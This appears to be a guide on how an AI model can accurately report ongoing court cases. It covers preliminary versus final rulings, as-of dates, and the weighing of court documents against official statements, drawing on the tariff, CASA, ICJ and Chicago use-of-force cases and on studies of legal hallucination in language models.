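The assistant may well have searched before writing this. According to Monday's article, a judge blocked the law, and a careless reader could take that as support. The advice about tax sounds prudent but doesn't correct the mistake, and the manager might then destroy records that the company needs.

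A good reply would be:

> I wouldn't delete them yet, because the state can enforce the law for now. A federal judge barred it from doing so on Monday, but an appeals court put that order on hold on Thursday. No court has finally decided whether the law is valid, and a ruling on the appeal could change whether the state can enforce it. I last checked the appeals court's docket this morning, Friday. Other laws may also require you to keep these records, so I'd check with a lawyer before deleting any.

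This reply starts with the decision the manager has to make. It also explains where the mistaken belief probably came from, which makes the correction easier to accept. Simply calling the belief a misconception would puzzle someone who had read Monday's news. The reply also avoids overcorrecting, since a manager told only that the law is in force might assume the lawsuit is over.

The assistant should correct a premise only when it has evidence against it. If the manager mentions a ruling that the assistant can't find, the ruling may be too recent to appear in search results, so the assistant should say "I can't find a report of that ruling" rather than "There was no such ruling."

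### Choosing the as-of date

The as-of date is the latest date the evidence covers, which may be earlier than the day of the answer. If the assistant opens the appeals court's docket on Friday morning and the stay is the last entry, it can write "as of Friday morning". If it can't open the docket and its newest source is Monday's article, it can only write "as of Monday". Writing "as of Friday" because it searched on Friday would give the manager false confidence.

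When a search finds nothing recent, the assistant should report only that. It should say "The latest report I found is from Monday" rather than "Nothing has changed since Monday", which may be false. Several outlets would probably report a stay in a national dispute within hours, so finding no report after a thorough search is some evidence that there hasn't been one. In a small local case, finding no report means very little. The assistant can give the user the case number, if it has it, and suggest calling the court clerk.

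An assistant without search has to rely on its training. Suppose that the judge had blocked the law in May, and that the model's training data ends in June. A useful answer would be:

> In May a federal judge barred the state from enforcing this law. My information ends in June, and I can't check for later rulings. If a higher court has since put that order on hold, the state may be able to enforce the law. I suggest looking at the docket or a news report from this week before you decide.

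This gives the manager the model's information and points out what could have changed, with no guess about whether it has. A bare warning that the information may be out of date would be less helpful, because the manager wouldn't know what to look for.

### Conversations and summaries that outlast their facts

An answer can also go out of date within a conversation. Suppose the manager asks about the law on Monday evening, and the assistant correctly replies that the state can't enforce it. On Friday the manager asks in the same chat, "So we don't need to publish anything this week?" Monday's answer is still in the text that the model reads, but the assistant should treat it as an old source and search again.

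Earlier models were poor at judging when to do this. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models conversations with different time gaps before the user's last message. Each model could answer directly or use a tool such as search again, and the researchers compared its choice with the one people preferred. Even with the time marked on every message, no model scored above 65%, when guessing would score 50%. Models used tools more often as conversations grew longer, even though the number of messages is a poor guide to how much time has passed. Telling models to consider the elapsed time made almost no difference, but further training on examples greatly improved the models that received it.

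Newer models check the date more reliably, but don't always use it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, tested five models on invented Chinese conversations about appointments such as medical check-ups and visa interviews. The user came back one or four months after the appointment and asked how to plan the evening. In 42 of 92 answers, the model looked up the date and still treated the appointment as upcoming, often after writing in its reasoning that the day had passed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never made this mistake after checking the date, while the earlier DeepSeek-V4-Flash made it in 20 of 24 answers.

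The error disappeared when the researchers gave the models the current date, the date of the appointment and whether that date had passed. Software can easily do this for a court date. But many of the answers then implied that the appointment had taken place, though the models had no way to confirm this. A court may postpone a hearing, or the parties may settle first. If a chat from May mentions a hearing on 12 June and the user returns in July, the assistant should say that the court had scheduled the hearing for 12 June and search for what happened.

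A scheduled summary needs even more care, because no one asks a new question that might prompt a check. Suppose the manager has an assistant send an update on the lawsuit every Monday. The assistant should start each update from a new search, since editing last week's text can carry an old ruling forward indefinitely. It should also state the date its information is current to and correct anything in the previous update that is no longer true. For example, it could write, "I reported last Monday that the state could not enforce the law. That changed on Thursday." A weekly update would still leave the manager with the wrong answer from Thursday to the following Monday, so a daily docket check with an alert for new orders would be better if the assistant can do it.

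## Telling preliminary rulings from final ones

The delivery company's manager can learn from a docket alert that a court has issued an order, but someone still has to work out what kind of order it is. Many legal terms sound more final than they are, and the parties may exaggerate further, as the attorney general did by saying that Thursday's stay had "upheld" the delivery law.

The assistant needs to establish separately whether the court has decided who is right and whether its ruling is in force. A court can hold a policy unlawful but leave it in effect for months, or suspend a policy without deciding whether it is lawful.

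### What each ruling decides and leaves open

The table covers the most common rulings in US cases. Most of the examples continue the delivery case, but those for verdicts and settlements use a hypothetical suit in which drivers sue a delivery company for unpaid wages.

| Ruling | What it decides | What it leaves open | Accurate sentence | Misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | What the parties must do for the next few days, sometimes before the judge has heard the other side | Whether the plaintiff gets a longer order; the merits | "A judge barred the state from enforcing the law until a hearing next week." | "A judge struck down the law." |
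| Preliminary injunction | What the parties must do while the lawsuit continues | The merits | "A judge barred enforcement for now, finding that the association is likely to win." | "A judge ruled that the law is invalid." |
| Administrative stay | That a ruling is on hold while the court reads a request for a longer stay | Whether the longer stay is deserved; the merits | "The appeals court paused the order while it considers the state's request." | "The appeals court sided with the state." |
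| Stay pending appeal | That a ruling is on hold until the appeal ends | Whether the ruling was correct | "The state can enforce the law during the appeal." | "The appeals court upheld the law." |
| Dismissal with prejudice | That the plaintiff cannot bring the same claim again | An appeal | "The judge dismissed the claim, and the association cannot refile it." | "Nothing can revive the case." |
| Dismissal without prejudice | That this lawsuit ends, often because of a fault in how or where the plaintiff filed it | Whether the claim is right; a new lawsuit | "The judge dismissed the case because the association sued in the wrong court." | "The judge found that the law is valid." |
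| Summary judgment | A claim, without a trial, because the parties have no real dispute about the facts that matter | An appeal; sometimes other claims or the remedy | "The judge ruled without a trial that the law is invalid." | "The judge made a preliminary finding against the law." |
| Verdict | The jury's answer on guilt or liability | The judgment or sentence; requests for a new trial; often an appeal | "A jury found that the company underpaid its drivers." | "The case is over and the company must pay today." |
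| Final judgment | The whole case in that court | An appeal | "The trial court ruled for the association, and the state can appeal." | "The law is gone for good." |
| Vacatur | That an earlier ruling no longer has effect | Often, who is right | "The appeals court cancelled the order because it covered too many companies." | "The appeals court found that the law is valid." |
| Remand | That a lower court must do more work | Whatever the higher court sent back | "The judge must now reconsider which companies the order protects." | "The case starts again from the beginning." |
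| Denial of Supreme Court review | That the Supreme Court will not hear this case | Whether the lower court was right; the same issue in another case | "The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the appeals court's ruling stands." | "The Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court." |
| Settlement | What the parties have agreed to do | Usually, who was right | "The company paid its drivers to settle the case and did not admit wrongdoing." | "The company admitted underpaying its drivers." |

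Most of the misleading sentences make a ruling sound more final than it is, but the one about summary judgment makes it sound less final. "No trial" can suggest that the judge has made only a preliminary ruling, even though summary judgment can end a case as completely as a trial would.

A single decision can also combine several of these rulings. An appeals court may affirm one part of a judgment, vacate another and remand the rest, so a one-word summary will probably be wrong about part of the result.

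### Why a preliminary injunction is not a win on the merits

A lawsuit can take years, and the plaintiff may suffer serious harm in the meantime. A preliminary injunction lets a judge prevent this harm before anyone has proved the case. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court listed four things a plaintiff must show to get one:

1. The plaintiff is likely to succeed on the merits.
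2. Without the injunction, the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later ruling could not put right.
3. The balance of hardship between the two sides favours the plaintiff.
4. The injunction is in the public interest.

Of the four factors a court considers before granting a preliminary injunction, only the likelihood of success concerns who is right, and it calls for a prediction. The other three concern the consequences of waiting for a final ruling. In *Winter*, environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training off California, because sonar can injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the limits the Navy had challenged, reasoning that the need for realistic training outweighed the groups' interests. It did not decide whether the Navy had broken environmental law. So when a party is denied a preliminary injunction, or loses one on appeal,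 the court has not necessarily rejected its legal claims.

A judge's findings of fact and conclusions of law in granting a preliminary injunction do not bind the court at trial. The Supreme Court explained in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that this is because judges grant these injunctions after hurried procedures and on incomplete evidence. In that case, a deaf graduate student sued to make the university pay for a sign-language interpreter and obtained a preliminary injunction. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the university had paid and the student had graduated. The justices still sent the case back for trial because no court had finally decided who should pay for the interpreter.

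*Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) applied the same idea to legal fees. Virginia had suspended the licences of drivers who did not pay court fines, and some of those drivers obtained a preliminary injunction. The state repealed the law before trial. A federal civil rights statute allows a "prevailing party" to recover its lawyers' fees, and the drivers said they had prevailed. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two, because the injunction was temporary and no court had given the drivers lasting relief on the merits.

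In everyday language the drivers had won, since they could drive again and the law was gone. An assistant can say so, as long as it also says what they won: "The drivers obtained a preliminary injunction, and Virginia repealed the law before the court reached a final decision." An assistant also shouldn't dismiss a preliminary injunction as a formality. If a judge has read both sides' briefs and thinks the plaintiff is likely to win, that is real evidence about the merits. The assistant should report it as a judge's view of what is likely.

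The test also varies between countries. An English judge deciding on an interim injunction usually asks only whether there is a serious question to be tried, and then weighs the consequences. An English order may therefore be even weaker evidence of who will win, and an assistant should not describe it with the American phrase "likely to succeed".

### When a temporary order guides other courts

The US Supreme Court has complicated the distinction between preliminary and final rulings by telling lower courts to follow its temporary orders in similar cases. In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, it let President Trump's removal of members of two federal labour boards stand while their lawsuits continued. Two months later, in *Trump v. Boyle*, it suspended a lower court's ruling that had reinstated three members of a consumer-safety commission, because it said *Wilcox* controlled the case. The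 Court wrote that its interim orders do not settle the merits, but they "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases".

Justice Gorsuch put it more sharply that August, in a case about cancelled research grants. In an opinion that Justice Kavanaugh joined, he wrote that lower-court judges are never free to defy the Court's decisions, and he faulted a judge for not following an earlier interim order. Justice Kagan had objected in *Boyle* that the Court was resting one thinly explained emergency order on another. When an order gives few reasons, it is hard for judges and assistants to tell which cases are alike.

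Such an order now both governs the parties temporarily and establishes how other judges should handle similar requests. In autumn 2025, an accurate account of *Wilcox* would have been "The Supreme Court let the removals stand while the lawsuits continue, and it expects lower courts to treat similar requests the same way." "The Supreme Court ruled that the president can remove these officials" would still have been wrong. The Court issued a final decision on a removal of this kind in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), reversing the district court ruling won by Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

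### The tariff case, date by date

The litigation over President Trump's emergency-powers tariffs included most of the rulings in the table. In early 2025 he imposed two sets of tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency. One set, whose stated purpose was to combat drug trafficking, covered goods from Canada, Mexico and China. The other put a duty of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners.

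Five small businesses and twelve states challenged the tariffs in the Court of International Trade, a specialist federal court, in the case that became *V.O.S. Selections*. Two other small businesses brought *Learning Resources* in an ordinary federal district court in Washington. The table follows the tariffs to the Supreme Court's decision and gives, for each date, a sentence that would have been accurate that evening.

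| Date | What happened | Accurate that evening |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | The trade court granted summary judgment against the government and permanently barred the tariffs | "A trade court ruled today that the emergency law does not authorise these tariffs and ordered the government to stop them. The government can appeal." |
| 29 May 2025 | An appeals court, the Federal Circuit, granted an administrative stay | "An appeals court has paused yesterday's ruling while it considers a longer pause. Importers still owe the tariffs." |
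| 10 June 2025 | The Federal Circuit granted a stay pending appeal | "The tariffs stay in force during the appeal. The appeals court has not decided whether they are lawful." |
| 20 June 2025 | The Supreme Court refused to speed up its handling of *Learning Resources* | "The Supreme Court declined to hurry its decision on whether to hear one of the tariff cases." |
| 29 August 2025 | The Federal Circuit ruled against the tariffs, vacated the injunction and delayed the effect of its own ruling | "The appeals court ruled that the emergency law does not authorise these tariffs, but importers still owe them for now." |
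| 9 September 2025 | The Supreme Court agreed to hear both cases | "The Supreme Court will decide whether the emergency law allows tariffs. Until then, importers still owe them." |
| 20 February 2026 | The Supreme Court ruled against the government | "The Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law does not authorise the president to impose tariffs." |

Importers still had to pay these tariffs for nearly nine months after a court first ruled them unlawful, up to the day before the Supreme Court's decision. An importer who asked only whether a court had ruled the tariffs unlawful, and was told only "yes", could have stopped paying and faced penalties.

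The trade court's "permanent" injunction was on hold within a day. In law, an injunction is permanent if it follows a decision on the merits, however long it lasts. The headline of CBS News' *Appeals court temporarily reinstates Trump tariffs* was slightly inaccurate, because the trade court had given the government ten days to comply and the government had never stopped collecting the tariffs. The Federal Circuit's order in *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025) was more precise. The judges stayed the rulings "until further notice while this court considers the motions papers", which shows that they had not yet considered those papers.

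The stay that the government won in June would have been a bad basis for an assistant to predict the outcome of the appeal. Less than twelve weeks later, the same court ruled against the government by seven votes to four. When the judges granted the stay, they wrote that both sides had made "substantial arguments on the merits", and they cited the usual factors for a stay, which resemble the test in *Winter* (Fed Circuit Blog, 2025).

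The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2025) for 20 June has a single sentence on the tariff case, denying a motion "to expedite consideration" of a petition. Reporting this as "Supreme Court rejects tariff challenge" would have misrepresented a decision about timing as one about the law. The Court granted the same petition in September.

August's decision is the hardest of the seven to summarise because parts of it favoured each side. The Federal Circuit agreed with the trade court that IEEPA did not authorise these tariffs, but it vacated the injunction against them and told the trade court to reconsider whom any new injunction should protect. It also withheld its mandate, the document that puts an appeals court's ruling into effect, until at least 14 October, as Fed Circuit Blog (2025) records. A reader who saw only "vacated" could have concluded that the government had won. The law firm Jenner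 & Block avoided this problem by following *Federal Circuit Affirms Invalidation of Trump's IEEPA Tariffs* with "Tariffs Remain in Effect Pending Supreme Court Review" in its headline.

The name of the final decision, the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), can mislead readers about the outcome of that company's lawsuit. The justices agreed with Learning Resources that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, but also held that the company had sued in the wrong court. They therefore affirmed the judgment in *V.O.S. Selections*, vacated the one in *Learning Resources* and ordered that case dismissed for lack of jurisdiction, because the district court had no power to hear it. *A Puzzle about Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, discusses why the decision bears that case's name. The Supreme Court's formal judgment in *Learning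 Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) also awarded the two companies in that case their costs. An assistant asked "Did Learning Resources win?" should therefore give an answer such as "The Supreme Court accepted its argument about the law but ordered the dismissal of its lawsuit, which belonged in the trade court."

"The Supreme Court struck down Trump's tariffs" is too broad, because the ruling covers only tariffs that rest on IEEPA, and the president had imposed others under different laws. Six justices joined the holding, but only three of them relied on the "major questions" doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for powers of great economic or political significance. An assistant would be wrong to attribute the doctrine to "the Court" in this case, because that part of the opinion had no majority.

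Even then, the decision did not settle how importers would get their money back. The Federal Circuit's order of 2 March in *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) shows that the two sides were still disputing when the appeals court should issue its mandate. The Supreme Court issued its formal judgment on 24 March, according to its docket for *Trump v. V.O.S. Selections, Inc.* (2025). *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, a regularly updated case history by Jillson, Chen and colleagues (2025), records that the other case was dismissed on 3 April.

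A similar sequence began soon afterwards. Bloomberg Law's *Court Halts Order Finding New Trump Tariffs Unlawful for Now* (2026) reported on 12 May that the Federal Circuit had granted an administrative stay of a ruling against the president's newer global tariffs. An assistant asked that evening whether "the Trump tariffs" were legal would first have had to find out which tariffs the user meant.

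### A ruling about remedies: Trump v. CASA

The Federal Circuit vacated the tariff injunction in August because of a Supreme Court decision in a case about birthright citizenship. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States, including those whose mothers were in the country illegally and whose fathers were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Three district courts issued preliminary injunctions blocking the order nationwide. The government asked the Supreme Court to narrow the injunctions, but not to decide whether the order was constitutional.

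The Court granted the government's request in *Trump v. CASA* on 27 June 2025. BCLP's *Federal Circuit Affirms IEEPA Tariffs Invalidation But Questions Persist*, a law firm's briefing, quotes the central holding that universal injunctions "likely exceed the equitable authority that Congress has granted to federal courts". A universal injunction bars the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who have not sued. The decision therefore limited the remedies judges can give, without deciding who is a citizen.

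Summaries easily confuse the subject of a case with the question the court answered. "Supreme Court backs Trump on birthright citizenship" names the right subject but misstates the ruling. An accurate summary would be "The Supreme Court limited judges' power to block the citizenship order nationwide, without deciding whether the order is constitutional." Because *CASA* concerned remedies in general, it also affected the tariff case two months later.

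Even specialists can drop a qualifier. Jenner & Block's article on the tariff ruling says *CASA* held that courts "may not" grant injunctions reaching beyond the plaintiffs. The Court wrote that such injunctions "likely" exceed courts' authority, and it still allowed an injunction that benefits other people if the plaintiffs cannot get complete relief without it. Class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group, also remained available.

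Opponents of the citizenship order used that route within days. On 10 July 2025 a federal judge in New Hampshire blocked the order for a nationwide class of affected children. In December the Supreme Court agreed to review the order's legality in that case, *Trump v. Barbara*. An assistant should look to *Barbara* for whether the order is valid and should not use *CASA* to predict the outcome.

### International orders and arrest warrants

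International courts also issue temporary orders, and one of them led to a widely repeated mistake. In a case at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, South Africa claimed that Israel was violating the Genocide Convention in Gaza. On 26 January 2024 the ICJ ordered "provisional measures", which are similar to a preliminary injunction. It ordered Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent acts of genocide and to allow humanitarian aid into Gaza. The court did not decide whether Israel had committed genocide.

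Before the ICJ can order provisional measures, it must find that the rights a state wants to protect are plausible. It concluded that at least some of the rights South Africa claimed met this standard, including the right of Palestinians in Gaza to protection from genocide. Many news outlets applied the word to the allegation instead, reporting that the court had found a "plausible" case of genocide.

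Joan Donoghue, the court's president when it made the order, corrected this in a BBC interview in April 2024, after leaving the bench. She said the court "didn't decide that the claim of genocide was plausible". It had decided that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection and that South Africa could bring the claim. She added that the order did emphasise the risk of irreparable harm to that right. Some international lawyers think the plausibility test also involves looking at the facts, and the court did describe conditions in Gaza before reaching its conclusion. Either way, the finding was a condition for temporary measures.

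An assistant that relies on the number of matching articles would probably repeat the mistake, because articles with the shorthand greatly outnumber copies of the order. An accurate sentence would be:

In January 2024 the International Court of Justice ordered Israel to take steps to prevent genocide in Gaza while the case continues. It found that Palestinians' right to protection from genocide was plausible and at risk, but did not decide whether Israel had committed genocide.

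A shorter summary is even riskier. On 21 November 2024 the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Apple's iPhone software, which condensed several news alerts into one line, shortened a *New York Times* alert about the warrant to "Netanyahu arrested". It dropped the word "warrant", so the summary described an arrest that had not happened. A warrant authorises an arrest, but the court has no police force and depends on governments to carry it out.

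Weeks later the same feature sent a false alert, under the BBC's name, that a man charged with murdering an American health-insurance executive had shot himself. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025. Products with room for only one line, such as a phone's lock screen or a smart speaker, still face the same constraint. If there isn't room for both the event and its legal type, the product should show the publisher's own headline.

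### How well models read rulings

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 on US case law. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *Hallucinating Law* (2024), the researchers put more than 200,000 questions to each model. The models gave false answers at least 75% of the time when asked for a court's core holding, and most did no better than guessing when asked how one case related to another. All three models are now obsolete and answered without search, so the 75% figure is out of date. Among Supreme Court cases, the models made the most errors on the oldest and newest, probably because their training text contained less about those cases. This pattern may persist in newer models.

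Legal publishers then built tools that search a database of real cases before answering. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put about 200 questions to three of these tools and to GPT-4 between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI did this in over a sixth of their answers and Westlaw's tool in a third. GPT-4 did worse than any of them. Many of the errors would be just as damaging in an account of a live case:

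- **Reversing a holding.** Westlaw's tool stated that the Supreme Court had established a rule about fraudulent loans, when the Court had held the exact opposite.
- **Treating a party's words as the court's.** The same tool wrote that a court had recognised players' property rights in an online game. The court had only described an announcement by the defendant, the game's maker.
- **Confusing levels of court.** It credited a federal appeals court with the view of a three-judge panel, although the full court had overruled the panel.
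- **Missing the outcome.** Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the very case in which the state's highest court had struck it down.

In each example the tool named a real case, so a user who checked only that the case existed would have found nothing wrong. Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system wrote its text first and then left out citations to cases marked as overruled. If so, it removed the citations that users most needed to check.

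A model given the right document can still misread it. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one. Each model received the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words, and was given three tasks. The table shows the results for the two strongest models.

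| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Name every case that this decision overruled | 71% | 73% |
| Did this decision overrule the earlier case? (always yes) | 75% | 42% |
| Did the earlier case overrule this decision? (always no) | 100% | 100% |

Both models got the third task right every time, but it needs only the dates, since an earlier case cannot overrule a later one. The second task requires reading, and on it Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times, while GPT-5 did so only 3 times but wrongly answered "false" 55 times. A user would probably prefer Gemini's caution to a false denial, though an assistant that can't confirm what the text it was given says isn't much help. On the first task, GPT-5 scored 82% for decisions since 1954 and only 35% for those before 1882, so it does better on modern opinions than its overall score suggests. Both models are more than a year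 old, and newer ones may read long opinions more reliably.

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026), the most recent of the four studies, is the only one to define a category for mistaking how a court disposed of a case. It tested 18 AI systems with legal search tools on 3,414 questions about Chinese law, and its 27 error types include the "procedural-outcome error". In its example, a system concludes that a court should "dismiss the claim", a ruling on the merits, when a jurisdictional defect means it should "dismiss the action". An assistant would make the same error if it reported that the Supreme Court had rejected Learning Resources' claim. These mistakes also tended to accompany others, with errors about procedural steps and errors about procedural consequences appearing together about 2.6 times as often as they would by chance.

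The best system in the study, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, made at least one error in 89% of its attempts. That isn't an everyday error rate, because for questions with fixed answers, Zhou and colleagues kept only those that six other models had failed on every try, and they counted mistakes in the reasoning as well as in the final answer. A more useful figure is 68%, the share of correct answers to those questions, averaged across the systems, that came with a legal error in the reasoning. Such a system could correctly tell the manager that the state can enforce the delivery law but give the wrong reason. It would then be likely to get a follow-up question wrong, such as what happens if the appeals court lifts the stay.

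None of the four studies was designed to test live cases. They used decided cases, exam questions and questions about settled or disputed points of law, for which the researchers could write an answer key in advance. But at least one question used by Magesh and colleagues concerned a live case. It asked whether people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals region that includes Texas. Ask Practical Law AI answered yes. The researchers marked this wrong because the Fifth Circuit had held in 2023, in *United States v. Rahimi*, that the federal ban on gun possession by such people was unconstitutional. They ran the question in March or April 2024, after the Supreme Court had heard the government's appeal. That June the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit, which made yes the correct answer.

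## Weighing court documents, official statements and commentary

An assistant can know exactly what kind of ruling an appeals court made and still find people describing it in other ways. The assistant will do better to ask what each source is good evidence for than to rank court documents first, official statements second and commentary last. A complaint, for example, is a court document but proves only what the plaintiff alleges, while a law professor's blog post may explain the ruling better than anything on the docket.

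| Source | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Order | What the court told the parties to do | Whether they obeyed; whether the order is still in force |
| Opinion | The court's findings and reasons | Facts that nobody put before the court |
| Docket | What the parties filed and the court ordered, and when | What any of it means |
| Complaint or brief | What one side alleges or argues | Whether it is true |
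| Sworn declaration | What a named witness will swear to | Whether the witness is right |
| Official's statement | The government's position and its plans | What a court decided, above all when the government is a party |
| News report | What happened at a hearing and how people reacted | The exact wording and legal effect of an order |
| Expert commentary | What a ruling may mean and why it matters | Where the case stands today |

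A witness who knowingly lies about something important in a sworn declaration commits perjury. A lawyer who puts an unfounded claim in a brief risks a penalty from the judge, but an official who puts one in a press release usually risks neither prosecution nor a court penalty. The oath makes a declaration better evidence than a brief, but the witness can still be mistaken, and a lawyer has often helped write the declaration.

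Commentary goes out of date fastest. A professor who gave an excellent account of Monday's order on Wednesday's podcast knew nothing about Thursday's stay.

### A case in which video contradicted officials

In autumn 2025 the US government stepped up immigration enforcement around Chicago under Operation Midway Blitz. Journalists, protesters and clergy sued, alleging that federal agents had used tear gas and other force on peaceful people. On 6 November Judge Sara Ellis of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois granted a preliminary injunction that limited the agents' use of force. She gave her reasons two weeks later in a 233-page opinion, *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2025).

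Ellis found the government's evidence "simply not credible". She wrote that the video clips the government had directed her to often showed the opposite of what it claimed. The government said that protesters outside a detention centre on 19 September had set off fireworks, refused orders and acted violently. In the video, agents open a gate on a line of people holding signs and almost immediately throw flashbang grenades and tear gas. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had also told the public that a cyclist threw a bike at agents. According to Ellis, the footage shows agents taking a protester's bike and throwing it aside.

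The opinion also shows that a declaration can include claims its author cannot support. A senior immigration official had declared that someone tore off an agent's beard and that protesters damaged a downspout at the detention centre. Under questioning, he acknowledged that he had no proof that anyone tore off the beard and did not know whether a person had damaged the downspout.

A DHS spokeswoman rejected the findings and insisted that the events Ellis had disbelieved did happen, WTTW News reports. If a user had asked that week whether a cyclist threw a bike at agents, a good answer would have been "DHS says so, but a judge who reviewed the video found that agents threw a protester's bike." That answer attributes both accounts and tells the user which one a court had tested.

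### When an official misdescribes a ruling

Suppose a state's labour department posts a notice that a judge's order "does not apply" to companies outside a trade association. The assistant should open the order and find the passage on whom it protects. If the judge barred enforcement against any company, the assistant can state that in its own voice and attribute the other reading: "The order covers all companies. The labour department says it covers only the association's members, but the text has no such limit." If the passage is unclear, the assistant should say so and attribute each reading to whoever holds it.

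The notice still matters to the manager because it is good evidence of what the department plans to do, and a company outside the association could receive a fine that it then has to fight in court.

Claims of victory are harder to check, because "win" has no fixed legal meaning. In March 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, vacated the Chicago injunction by two votes to one. Attorney General Pam Bondi called this a "huge legal win" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Appeals court lifts injunction on Trump's Chicago immigration operation*). Her description is defensible because the government had asked for this result, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the court had cleared the agents.

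The Seventh Circuit's decision in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2026) does not go that far. The plaintiffs had already dropped their lawsuit, and the majority thought the case was probably moot, meaning that no live dispute remained. The majority also called the injunction "overbroad" and "constitutionally suspect" and wanted to prevent it from affecting later cases, but it did not decide whether agents had used excessive force. The plaintiffs had claimed success too. When they asked to drop the suit, the board of the Chicago Headline Club, a journalists' group, said it had succeeded in restraining agents, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. An assistant should attribute both claims and state in its own voice what the court did.

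### When two filings give opposite facts

Suppose the association in the delivery case files a declaration saying that a rival used published pay figures to lure drivers away, and the state files one saying that the rival had the figures months earlier. The assistant cannot know who is right. In its own voice it can say only that the sides disagree and that the judge has not ruled on the point, and it should attribute everything else.

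Comparing the two can still help the user. A witness who saw the rival's spreadsheet is more useful than one who heard about it, and an attached email is better than either. If the state concedes in its brief that drivers left, the assistant can write "Both sides agree that drivers left." Silence is weaker evidence than a concession. Ellis gave weight to the government's failure to rebut the plaintiffs' declarations, but a party that has had only two days to reply may not have got to a point yet.

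When two sides' accounts conflict, the assistant shouldn't report a midpoint between them. If one side says that forty drivers left and the other says none did, reporting twenty would introduce a figure that nobody has claimed.

### When a news report and the docket disagree

Court documents are the better source for dates and the wording of orders. AlterNet reported that Ellis's ruling of 20 November issued an injunction "barring federal agents from using force in Chicago". She had issued the injunction two weeks earlier, and *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2025), the Seventh Circuit order that stayed it, describes it as forbidding "certain crowd control techniques". Even the lead plaintiff got a date wrong. *Judge orders release of sealed documents in federal agents' abuse case* (2026), on the Chicago Headline Club's website, dates the opinion 21 November, but the court stamped it 20 November.

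Other errors come from missing context. Sinkewicz's March headline said that the appeals court "lifts" the injunction, which is a fair description of vacating it. But the injunction had been on hold since 19 November, so vacating it did not immediately change the restrictions on agents.

Two news organisations gave conflicting accounts of one remark in the stay order. WTTW News reported that the appeals judges had "not overread" Ellis's order, whereas Bloomberg Law's *ICE Use-of-Force Injunction in Chicago Paused Pending Appeal* (2025) reported that they had warned people not to overread the stay order itself. The second version is more plausible, since judges who have just granted a temporary stay may well want to keep readers from treating it as a final ruling. An assistant that can open the order should check the wording there instead of choosing between the two reports.

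The docket can also lag behind the news. Ellis announced her injunction in court, and a reporter in the room can publish such a ruling before the clerk enters it. If a news report is newer than the last docket entry, the assistant should give both, with their times: "Reporters at this morning's hearing say the judge extended the order. The docket does not show it yet."

Users don't need to hear about every small mistake in news coverage. If a reporter gets a date wrong, the assistant can give the right one and mention the error only if the user seems to have read it.

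### When experts disagree about what a ruling means

The plaintiffs who dropped the Chicago lawsuit told the appeals court that the agents had left and that they had received no report of unconstitutional behaviour since 8 November. The *New York Times*, as quoted by the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, pointed out that dropping the suit would prevent an unfavourable ruling that could bind later cases. The Seventh Circuit noted that the plaintiffs withdrew soon after it stayed the injunction. All three explanations could be true. An assistant can give the sequence of events in its own voice, but it should attribute the explanations because no document proves a motive. The newspaper's point shows what commentary can add, since neither side had a reason to put it in a filing.

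Judges disagree too. Judge Easterbrook dissented in March. He would have dismissed the appeal and left Ellis's orders in place because nobody wanted to continue the case. His dissent did not change the outcome.

If two professors disagree about whether Monday's order protects companies outside the association, the assistant should start with what they agree on, such as that the order protects members. It can then name the phrase they read differently and check whether either works for a party to the case. Counting professors would be a poor way to settle the question, since those who write most about a case may not be typical.

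### False balance and its opposite

False balance means presenting two accounts as equally well supported when they are not. By late November 2025, the sentence "Protesters say agents attacked them, and DHS says agents were defending themselves" accurately reported what both sides said but left out that a judge had watched the videos.

An assistant can also err by treating one side's filing as fact, often by repeating a single word or phrase. Loevy's *In 233-Page Order Documenting Months of Terror, Brutality, and Lies*, a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, refers to immigration agents as "federal troops". An assistant that copied that phrase would be taking a side, as would one that called everyone at the protests a rioter.

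An assistant can also exaggerate a finding. Ellis acknowledged that agents had sometimes faced aggressive drivers, and that people threw objects at agents after the agents had used force. The opinion mostly favoured the protesters, but an assistant would misstate it by writing that "the judge found that the protesters did nothing wrong".

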